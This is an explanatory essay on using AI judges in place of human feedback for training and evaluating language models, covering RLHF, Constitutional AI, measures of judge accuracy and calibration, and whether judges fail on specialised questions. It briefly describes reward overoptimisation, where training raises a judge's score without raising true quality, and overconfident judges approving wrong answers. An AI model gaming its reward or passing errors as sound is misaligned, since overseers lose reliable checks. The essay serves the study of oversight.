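# Where human feedback remains necessary when AI systems supervise AI: specialised domains and adversarial inputs

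## What AI feedback is and what it still takes from people

AI feedback is information from an AI model, rather than a person, about the quality of an AI model's output. The model that gives the feedback, called an AI judge, may score an answer, compare two answers, or sort answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use AI feedback to train and test models. In human feedback, people supply judgements, corrections, reference answers or grading criteria for the same purposes.

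AI feedback is attractive mostly because it is cheaper and faster than human feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that preference labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from human annotators. Researchers disagree about how far AI feedback can replace human feedback, and their doubts are mostly about two situations. In a specialised domain such as medicine or law, telling a good answer from a bad one takes knowledge that most people lack, and the AI judge may lack it too. Under adversarial pressure, some process selects outputs because the judge favours them, such as a person trying to get a harmful request past a filter or a training run that reinforces whatever the judge scores highly.

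### From a human preference to a changed model

AI feedback replaced human feedback in one step of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model built to continue text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Forty hired contractors then ranked alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives an answer to a prompt a single score. The last step needed no human labels. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

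*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Suppose the model gives two answers. Answer A names an app that will do the job. Answer B advises against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. A human labeller marks B as better.

The reward model now has to learn to score B above A. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to answer y on prompt x, y_w for the answer the labeller preferred and y_l for the other. Training makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the labelled pairs:

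loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The function σ is 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any gap in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. In an invented example, the untrained reward model scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.1. The gap is −0.2, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers B is 45%, and the loss is 0.80. If training moves the scores to −1 for A and 1 for B, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

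After that the reward model stands in for the labeller. The language model gets a new prompt, perhaps about a neighbour's email account, and produces an answer in the manner of B. The score is higher than usual for such a prompt, so the update makes each word of that answer slightly more probable in that context. An answer in the manner of A scores low and becomes less probable. Lee and colleagues write the objective as

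(1 − β) × reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β was 0.05 in their experiments. The penalty is there to limit overoptimisation, in which training goes on raising the score after true quality has stopped rising. Nobody has looked at the email prompt. A person's verdict on one pair has travelled through the reward model to a case that the person never saw, and in this sense RLHF already leaves most of the judging to a model, a point that Bai and colleagues make themselves.

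### A model in the labeller's place

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes preference labels from a model instead of people and can leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers the first answer with the probability that a model does. This raises the questions of how well the labelling model's preferences match people's and how its bias affects the model trained on its labels.

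Lee and colleagues gave their judge instructions, the text and two candidate answers, and asked which answer was better. They took the verdict from the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token, rescaled to add up to one, rather than from its written answer. For the wifi pair, this might give 0.9 for answer B and 0.1 for answer A. A human choice usually enters training as a one or a zero, which taken alone would push the two answers' scores apart without limit. With a label of 0.9, the loss is smallest when the scores differ by about 2.2, so training separates the scores less when the judge's probabilities are closer to even.

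The order of the answers biased the judges' choices. When the team swapped the two answers, their largest judge chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and their smallest did so in 56%. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They also tried a variant with no separate reward model, in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training.

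### What people supplied in Constitutional AI

The best-known early use of AI feedback is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues developed at Anthropic. It replaced only the human labels for harmlessness, although people often describe it as training without human feedback.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model that already follows instructions responds to a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. The researchers then ask it to criticise that answer according to a written principle and use the criticism to rewrite it. They repeat this several times with randomly chosen principles, then train a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the wifi example, this process replaces the recommended app with advice against the break-in. The criticisms were often inaccurate, but the first revision still removed most of the harmful content.

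The second stage is RLAIF. The model from the first stage produces two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge chooses between them according to a principle, such as preferring the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A reward model is then trained on these labels together with labels from people.

| Ingredient | Who supplied it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
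| Principles | Researchers | 16 for each stage |
| Prompts meant to draw out harm | Crowdworkers | 42,496 |
| Further prompts of that kind | A model | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | Crowdworkers | 135,296 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | A model | 182,831 |
| Comparisons to test the finished models | Crowdworkers | 18,409 |

By this count, people still made about 43% of the preference labels used to train the reward model. They also made the helpfulness labels used to train the model that wrote the revisions, and they wrote example critiques and comparisons for the models to follow. The researchers also had to correct some of the judge's output. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly 0% or 100%, and the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60% because the trained model otherwise gave more extreme answers.

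Crowdworkers found the finished model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the workers who made the older harmlessness labels had tended to reward evasive replies, such as "I can't answer that", while Bai and colleagues told workers in the new tests to prefer replies that explained the objection. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this change probably lowered the scores of the models trained on human labels, so the result does not clearly show that AI labels are better.

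### The comparison of human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues ran the more direct comparison. They trained small versions of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google language model, on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, one model learned from existing human preference labels and another from labels produced by the largest PaLM 2. The baseline had not been through reinforcement learning. Human raters ranked the answers. The figures in brackets are the researchers' estimates for answers of equal length, since raters tend to favour longer ones.

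| Raters preferred | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled model over baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-labelled model over baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-labelled model over human-labelled model | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

For harmless dialogue, the raters judged each answer separately. They rated 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

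On these tasks, AI labels did as well as human labels or better, even with a judge that is now several generations old. But an ordinary reader can assess these tasks, for example by checking a summary of a Reddit post against the post. Lee and colleagues did not test a field that needs training. In their impact statement, they warn that a judge's biases can pass into the model trained on its labels and grow there. They call for extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, and write that trained human experts should count as the "gold standard" in those domains. They present this as a belief and report no experiment for it, so it shows how far they thought their result applied but isn't evidence that AI labels fail in medicine.

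### Measuring a judge

Researchers measure how good a judge is by comparing its verdicts with a ground truth, meaning verdicts they treat as correct, which usually come from an expert or a mechanical check. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the best judge agreed with the human label on 78% of the summary pairs, while people labelling the same dataset had agreed with one another on 73% to 77%. The 78% covers only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, which are presumably easier, so it may overstate how close the judge comes to matching people.

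Agreement is also a poor measure of an AI judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert and an AI judge each check 100 medical answers for serious errors (the numbers are again invented).

| | Expert: sound | Expert: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: sound | 84 | 6 |
| Judge: faulty | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 answers. But each of them calls 90 answers sound, and two people who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 82% of cases: 0.9 × 0.9 for "sound" plus 0.1 × 0.1 for "faulty". Cohen's kappa measures how much of the room above chance the judge has covered:

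κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A judge that labelled every answer sound would agree with this expert 90% of the time, more often than the judge in the table, but its kappa would be 0. Kappa does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. If the judge's task is to detect faulty answers, the six sound answers it flagged are false positives and the six faulty answers it passed are misses. In medicine, the misses would usually be the worse mistake.

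Agreement with human labels also does not settle how useful a judge is for training. The reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels predicted new human preferences between summaries 79% of the time, and those trained on AI labels 74%, but raters liked the resulting language models equally well. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and have people evaluate the outputs.

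People can also help a judge while it is working by giving it a reference answer or a rubric. With a reference answer, the judge can compare two texts without having to know the solution. A rubric is a written list of criteria to apply to each output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to questions whose answers no program can verify, and in specialised work experts often write them. When a person writes either aid, part of the knowledge the judge appears to have is that person's. A model can also write reference answers and rubrics, which removes this human contribution. A judge's accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which aids the judge was given.

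### What the leading developers disclose

Anthropic still trains its Claude models towards a constitution, but the document has changed considerably since 2022. Anthropic's 2023 account, *Claude's Constitution*, described the two stages above and stated that the model received no human data on harmlessness. Many people inside and outside the company contributed to the January 2026 version. According to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude now uses the text to produce training data, including example conversations and AI feedback in the form of rankings of possible responses. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic lists three ingredients of this training: synthetic documents that reflect the constitution, example responses to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement learning environments.

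Crowd workers still help to improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to the company's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The card doesn't state how many labels they make or whether their preferences now cover harmlessness. The November card for version 5.2 seems to have added nothing on this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these cards at length, found no meaningful difference in the training section.

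OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* also lists both synthetic data and human-generated text, along with public and partnership data, but the list doesn't show where the preference labels come from. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports test results on difficult requests taken from real use and from human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

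For Google, the clearest statements concern the Gemini 3 series, which the company has since superseded. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. The safety results in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red-teaming. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which grades the company on openness, marks its methods of acquiring data, including human annotation, as not disclosed because Google introduces them with "for example", so a reader cannot tell whether the list is complete.

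All three companies report some use of people, but in these descriptions none gives the ratio of human to model-made preference labels or says whether it is higher in medicine than in casual conversation. Current practice is therefore weak evidence on whether human feedback is necessary, since a company may keep its crowd workers because models cannot replace them, out of caution, or because the contracts are still running.

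### Three senses of "necessary"

The claim that human feedback remains necessary can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim that human feedback is necessary may mean that people know something the AI judge does not. A cardiologist, for example, may notice a dangerous dose in a fluent paragraph that the model would approve. Whether people are needed for this reason depends on the judge and the field, and a better model can remove the need. The results of Lee and colleagues are evidence against such a need for summaries and everyday dialogue in 2023, but they don't settle the question for cardiology.

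The claim that human feedback remains necessary may instead be about measurement. Even an excellent AI judge makes errors, and its developers need verdicts from another source to learn how many. A mechanical check may provide these verdicts in mathematics or programming, but elsewhere they usually come from people. In both of the studies above, the evidence that AI labels worked came from human raters. Measuring a judge may take far fewer labels than replacing it, so developers can still need human labels for measurement after people have stopped labelling training data altogether.

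The remaining claim is about the authority to decide what the system should aim at. Constitutional AI describes crowdworkers who rewarded evasive replies. Bai and colleagues decided that they wanted an assistant that explains its refusals, and they changed the instructions. The crowdworkers had not made a factual error that a better-informed judge would have caught, and accuracy does not determine who may make such a decision. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values. Anthropic's constitution takes precedence over other guidance for Claude that conflicts with it, and Bai and colleagues thought that a wider group of stakeholders should rework the principles they had improvised.

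People can exercise authority over AI feedback with very few words. In Constitutional AI, sixteen short principles guided 182,831 labels. Principles that short leave much open to interpretation, so the judge model determined what counted as harmful in each pair. Whether it applied the word as intended is a question of measurement, which someone has to answer by checking a sample of its verdicts.

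## The argument that a judge fails where it could not have answered

The case for human feedback in specialised fields rests mostly on the idea that a model is a poor judge of answers to questions it could not have answered itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) suggests more cautiously that how well a model performs a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task.

1. Feedback on an answer helps only if it tracks whether the answer is correct.
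2. Without outside help, a judge tracks correctness poorly on questions it cannot answer itself.
3. Nothing in the judge's verdict reliably shows which questions these are.
4. So the correct information has to come from outside the judge.

Steps 1 and 2 already imply that a judge needs help on the questions it cannot answer. Step 3 makes the problem larger, because if a judge could flag those questions, developers could send them to an expert and trust the judge on the rest. Step 4 doesn't mention people, so the argument needs another premise to show that human feedback is necessary, namely that only people can supply the missing information.

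### Whether feedback has to be correct

Wrong feedback can be worse than none. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a model revise its answers to prompts that set checkable constraints. When the criticism came from a judge that had not seen the task, the share of constraints the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose to 87% when the researchers told the model to revise without giving feedback, and to 90% when they gave it an accurate list of its failures. Few real judges are so badly informed, but the share fell nearly as much when the judge saw the user's request without the constraints.

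The best objection to step 1 is that training averages over many labels, so random mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with probability p and its mistakes are random. The reward model's loss is then smallest when it scores the better answer higher by log(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.6 this gap is about 0.41, so even a judge only slightly better than chance can train the reward model to rank the answers correctly if it supplies enough labels. This may be why, in the PaLM 2 experiments described earlier, AI labels predicted human preferences less well than human labels did but produced models that people liked equally.

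The objection fails when the judge's mistakes are systematic. If a judge usually prefers a particular wrong treatment of leases, p is below 0.5 for those questions, and more labels only reinforce the mistake. Step 1 is therefore too strong, because feedback only has to be right more often than wrong on each kind of question. An experiment could test how much the pattern of errors matters by training one copy of a model on a judge's actual labels and another on labels with the same number of errors placed at random. Experts would then grade both copies. If the two did equally well, the pattern would matter less than the argument assumes.

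### The finance questions in *No Free Labels*

The most direct evidence for step 2 comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026). Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, in 80 two-part conversations, together with reference answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure". A response counted as incorrect if any part of it was wrong.

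One of the finance questions concerns IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. On 1 April 2023 Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years. She pays $3,000 at once, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. How does the lease affect her accounts for 2023?

IFRS 16 normally requires a company to record a leased item as an asset, with a matching debt. It permits a simpler treatment if the lease lasts 12 months or less or the item has a low value. Abigail's lease is too long to qualify by its length, but the standard lists telephones among its examples of low-value items. She can therefore spread the rent evenly over the two years:

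- The total rent is 3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000 = $21,000, or $10,500 a year.
- The expense for April to December is 10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875.
- She has paid $3,000 of this, so she records another $4,875 as owed.

The standard's commentary gives $5,000 as a guide to low value, and this applies to the value of each telephone when new. A response might argue that $21,000 is far above the guide, so the simpler treatment is not available. A judge that doesn't know how the guide applies has little reason to object, because the response sounds careful and its arithmetic is correct. With the reference answer, the judge only has to look for $7,875 and $4,875.

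Five of the six models also served as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. Krumdick and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the order changed the choice. They then sorted the questions by whether the judge itself had answered them correctly. They report agreement between the judge and the human annotators as Cohen's kappa.

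| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own answer | Expert's answer | Could not answer: no reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

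All five judges did worse on questions they could not answer, and giving them an expert's reference answer recovered most of the loss. For GPT-4o, the strongest judge on the finance questions, kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it could not. An expert's reference raised the 0.30 to 0.83. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference lowered it to 0.16, presumably because the judge then compared each response with its own mistake. The margins of error on the 0.30 and the 0.16 are nearly 0.1 each, so the drop to 0.16 is much less certain than the rise to 0.83. The pattern was similar when GPT-4o graded one response at a time. On questions it could not answer, kappa was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with an expert's.

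These results are partly circular. The annotators had the reference answers in front of them and were told to grade as if the reference were correct, even when they found an error in it. A judge with the same reference will agree with them partly for that reason. In the lease question, for example, the simpler treatment is optional, so a response that recorded the telephones as an asset could comply with the standard and still be marked wrong. A faulty reference could also make a judge look wrong both when it answers the question and when it grades, which would exaggerate the link between the two kinds of error. The professionals checked every reference repeatedly, which should keep the effect small.

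### Ignorance or difficulty

The best objection to step 2 comes from *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), in which 11 judges graded responses from three weaker models on 21 tasks. At first, the results seem to show the same pattern. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score as a judge was 91% on questions it could answer and 35% on the rest. F1 combines the share of approved responses that are correct with the share of correct responses that the judge approves.

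But where a strong judge fails a question, the weaker models have usually failed it too, so most of the responses it has to grade are wrong. The judges also approved too many responses, marking 11 to 22 percentage points more of them correct on MMLU-Pro than actually were. A judge that approved every response without assessing it would have an F1 of 89% where 80% of responses are correct and 33% where 20% are correct, a gap close to Gemini's.

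Lin and colleagues therefore held the correctness of the response fixed. For each question, let G record whether the judge could answer it, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the response was correct. The partial correlation between answering and judging is

r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

Across 11 judges and three datasets, the correlation between answering ability and judging ability was always positive, but it was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never above 0.5. The paper concludes that judging ability is "largely independent" of answering ability.

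That conclusion seems too strong, because two yes-or-no variables can have a low correlation even when one makes a large difference to the other. Suppose a judge can answer 70% of the questions, and its verdicts are right 85% of the time on those and 60% of the time on the others. The correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly is only 0.27, although the judge does little better than chance on the questions it cannot answer.

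The pairwise test in *No Free Labels* also avoids the problem. Every pair contains one correct response, so a judge gains nothing by leaning towards approval. GPT-4o judged the same pairs with and without the references, and its kappa on the questions it could not answer was 0.53 higher with them. This suggests that the main obstacle was missing information, rather than some other difficulty such as wrong responses that differ from the right one in a single detail. A cleaner test would show the same responses to two judges of similar general ability, only one of which can answer the question. Step 2 would also need an exception for tasks that are easier to check than to do.

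### Right and wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues also tested what makes a reference useful by giving all five judges different kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, which experts had judged correct | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 |
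| Edited to contain errors | 0.21 |

The verified GPT-4o references recovered about two thirds of the gain from expert ones, so most of the benefit seems to come from having someone check the reference rather than from having a person write it. But using a model's references works only where the model can produce a correct answer. GPT-4o failed about a third of the finance questions, and an expert would have had to write or repair the references for those.

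Unchecked references are risky. MT-Bench came with references written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues examined had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. The table suggests that a reference with errors is worse than no reference.

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a good summary of a news article along with the article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article.

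A judge also has to follow the reference it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected responses that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. An expert's reference is therefore more likely to override GPT-5's mistakes than GPT-4o's, but errors in the reference are also more likely to affect GPT-5's verdicts, so checking the reference is more important.

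References help human graders too. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, two of the researchers graded answers using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88) and reported that the task did not require specialised legal expertise. An AI judge agreed with the human grades in 88% of cases. Most of the legal knowledge was in the official answers, which a person had to supply only once.

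### Disputed answers and newer judges

Krumdick and colleagues excluded 14% of the responses because the annotators reached no consensus or agreed only that they weren't sure. All three annotators gave the same definite verdict on 54%. In the released labels, one annotator marked a GPT-4o answer from a conversation about pension plans as correct and two chose "Not sure", although all three had a reference. The kappas above therefore measure agreement on questions with fairly settled answers. Practitioners may meet a larger share of disputed questions.

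When experts disagree, it is hard to say whether a judge has failed. For *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts compared research questions and agreed with each other in 60% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with one expert in 72% of cases and with the other in 46%. It agreed with another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 86%, so the two models seem to share a standard that the experts don't. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a result that favours the judge. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, while experts agreed with one another on 58%, though the test used only ten pairs of reports.

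The five judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, and current models could probably answer many of the finance questions that those judges could not. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra. It compared GPT-6 with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options and writes no text. Jev came within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and checking claims against supplied evidence. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge has to work out the right answer.

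This fits step 2, and it also suggests that judges need help on fewer questions as models improve. Some of these questions remain, since every language model that Li and colleagues tested was close to chance on long prose without a reference. Their study doesn't sort questions by whether the judge could answer them, so it can't show whether the gap that Krumdick and colleagues found has narrowed for questions that a current model still can't answer.

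### What a judge's confidence reveals

Step 3 would be false if judges were unsure of their verdicts on questions they cannot answer. A judge's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right, so that, for example, about 80% of verdicts with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

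A model can overestimate its chances of success and still tell which problems it is more likely to solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. For the 87 that survived an audit, it put its chance of success at 62% on average, but it settled only nine (10%). It still tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it settled (AUROC 0.71). It settled 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

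*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, reports the opposite result. Claude Opus 4.8's confidence in its proofs had a calibration error of about 2%. But an automatic verifier accepted only about 2% of those proofs, so a model could get an error that low by giving every proof a confidence near 2%, even if it couldn't tell which were sound. Both tests concern a model's own work on very hard mathematics, and the results may not apply to judging someone else's accounting.

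How researchers measure a model's confidence also matters. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared the confidence that models state in words or numbers with the probabilities they assign to the possible answers. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated confidence and between 0.62 and 0.80 for the probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found nearly the same difference. Asking a judge how sure it is therefore seems a poor way to find its weak spots.

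*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges usually err towards overconfidence. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a small untrained judge gave most answers 10 out of 10 whether or not they were right, and training made its ratings far more informative. Newer judges can also be overconfident. Li and colleagues found that 25% to 41% of GPT-6's errors when judging pairs of answers had a confidence of at least 90%, compared with 12% to 21% of Jev's.

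A related test is whether a model declines to choose when every option is wrong. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. The model had to pick from a list what the earlier case decided, or answer that no option applied. Demir replaced the correct option in 1,670 items with a similar one from another case. Six text-writing models still picked an option in 38% to 86% of these items. Jev did so in 30%, but it also wrongly declined 26% of the items that did have a correct option. Demir used cheaper models with little reasoning, so the strongest models might do better.

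The best objection to step 3 is that developers can already use confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, they sent 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a panel of AIs voted on which of two versions would win in tests on real users. The panel's kappa with the test results was 0.14 over all cases and 0.29 over the 49% with the widest vote margins. Requiring a unanimous vote cut coverage to 25% and didn't raise kappa further.

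So confidence does carry information, and step 3 is false if it means that a verdict reveals nothing. But a developer can't tell how reliable a given level of confidence is without some verdicts already known to be right or wrong. Li and colleagues recommend using about 100 labelled cases from each new kind of work to set the threshold. The judges were still confident on long prose without a reference, where their accuracy was close to chance, so a threshold taken from easier work would have let their errors through.

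Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use labelled cases to decide which of a judge's verdicts to accept. They count the judge's errors among the verdicts below a given level of uncertainty, and from that count they calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, which holds with 95% confidence. They then choose the uncertainty threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this limit below a target. If the judge makes no errors in m accepted verdicts, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), so with a threshold fixed in advance it takes 59 error-free verdicts to get below 5%. The calculation assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, so the limit would no longer hold under distribution shift.

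Developers have looked for signs of error that need no labels, but these tend to miss exactly the errors that come from ignorance:

- **Agreement between models.** *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that other language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, so a second opinion from another model would not have exposed them.
- **Cross-examination.** In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model challenged another's answers. Errors that came from a confident false belief were harder to catch than errors in a chain of reasoning.
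- **Stability.** *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) scored seven judges at 0.945 for keeping the same verdict when only the wording changed, and at 0.319 for changing it when the content did.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that claims about a judge's accuracy need labels of known correctness. Step 3 would be better as the claim that nothing in a verdict shows how far to trust it until someone has checked the judge on similar cases. To refute this claim, researchers would need a threshold, set without labels from the field in question, that keeps a judge's errors low across several specialised fields.

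### Outside information that is not human

The obvious objection to using step 4 to argue for human feedback is that a document or a search engine can supply the missing information. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not estimate the cost from them. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

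In a larger test, on new cases that nobody had to label, three judges tried to pick out claims that a source did not support. Their balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, the best judge without the source did much worse than the weakest judge with it.

When the judge built by Badshah and colleagues is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and it passes the case on for human review only if it is still uncertain. The search recovered many verdicts the judge would otherwise have withheld. But the questions were general knowledge, which the web covers well. In the lease example, a search would probably find the $5,000 guide, but the judge would still have to apply it to each telephone.

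A judge can also write its own answer first and use it as a reference. Lin and colleagues found that this improved judging on MMLU-Pro once the judge could answer more than half of the questions. The method fails where the judge most needs help, as in GPT-4o's fall from 0.30 to 0.16.

None of these experiments settles whether the outside information has to come from people. A direct test would have a current judge grade responses to questions it cannot answer, using an expert's reference, an unchecked reference from a stronger model, or search results. Experts who had not seen the references would grade the same responses. If the stronger model's references worked as well as the expert's, people would no longer have to supply the knowledge in that field, but the test would still have depended on the experts' grades.

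## When checking is easier than solving

A judge can sometimes recognise a correct answer that it could never have found, and then step 2 of the argument from ignorance fails. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude Fable, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then according to the conjecture the map can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces Alpöge's map, which turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

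- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A computer algebra program can confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Arithmetic is enough to check that the inputs (1, 0, 2) and (0, 6, −142) both give (2, 6, 0), so the map can't be reversed. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the counterexample was short enough for other mathematicians to verify easily.

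The gap between solving and checking is how much more time and knowledge it takes to find a correct answer than to recognise one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of checking from complexity theory. A yes-or-no question is checkable in time T if every instance whose answer is "yes" has a proof that a machine can verify in that time, consulting human judgement where necessary, and no instance whose answer is "no" has such a proof. Finding the proof may take any amount of time.

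On this definition, the judge needs a proof as well as an answer. If Alpöge had posted only the words "the conjecture is false", nobody could have checked them. A failed check doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because a correct answer can come with a bad proof. Most answers outside mathematics come with nothing like a proof. The finance responses in *No Free Labels*, for example, contained arithmetic that a judge could check, but nothing to prove that the accounting rule was the right one.

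### From formal proofs to long-term advice

Tasks differ in how much of an answer's quality a check can reach.

| Output | What a judge can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step | Whether the statement says what its author meant |
| Code with tests | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the tests ask for the right behaviour |
| Factual claims with sources | Whether each source supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and what the answer omits |
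| Long professional report | Single figures and citations | Omissions, and the judgement that connects the parts |
| Advice with results years later | The reasoning | Whether the advice works |

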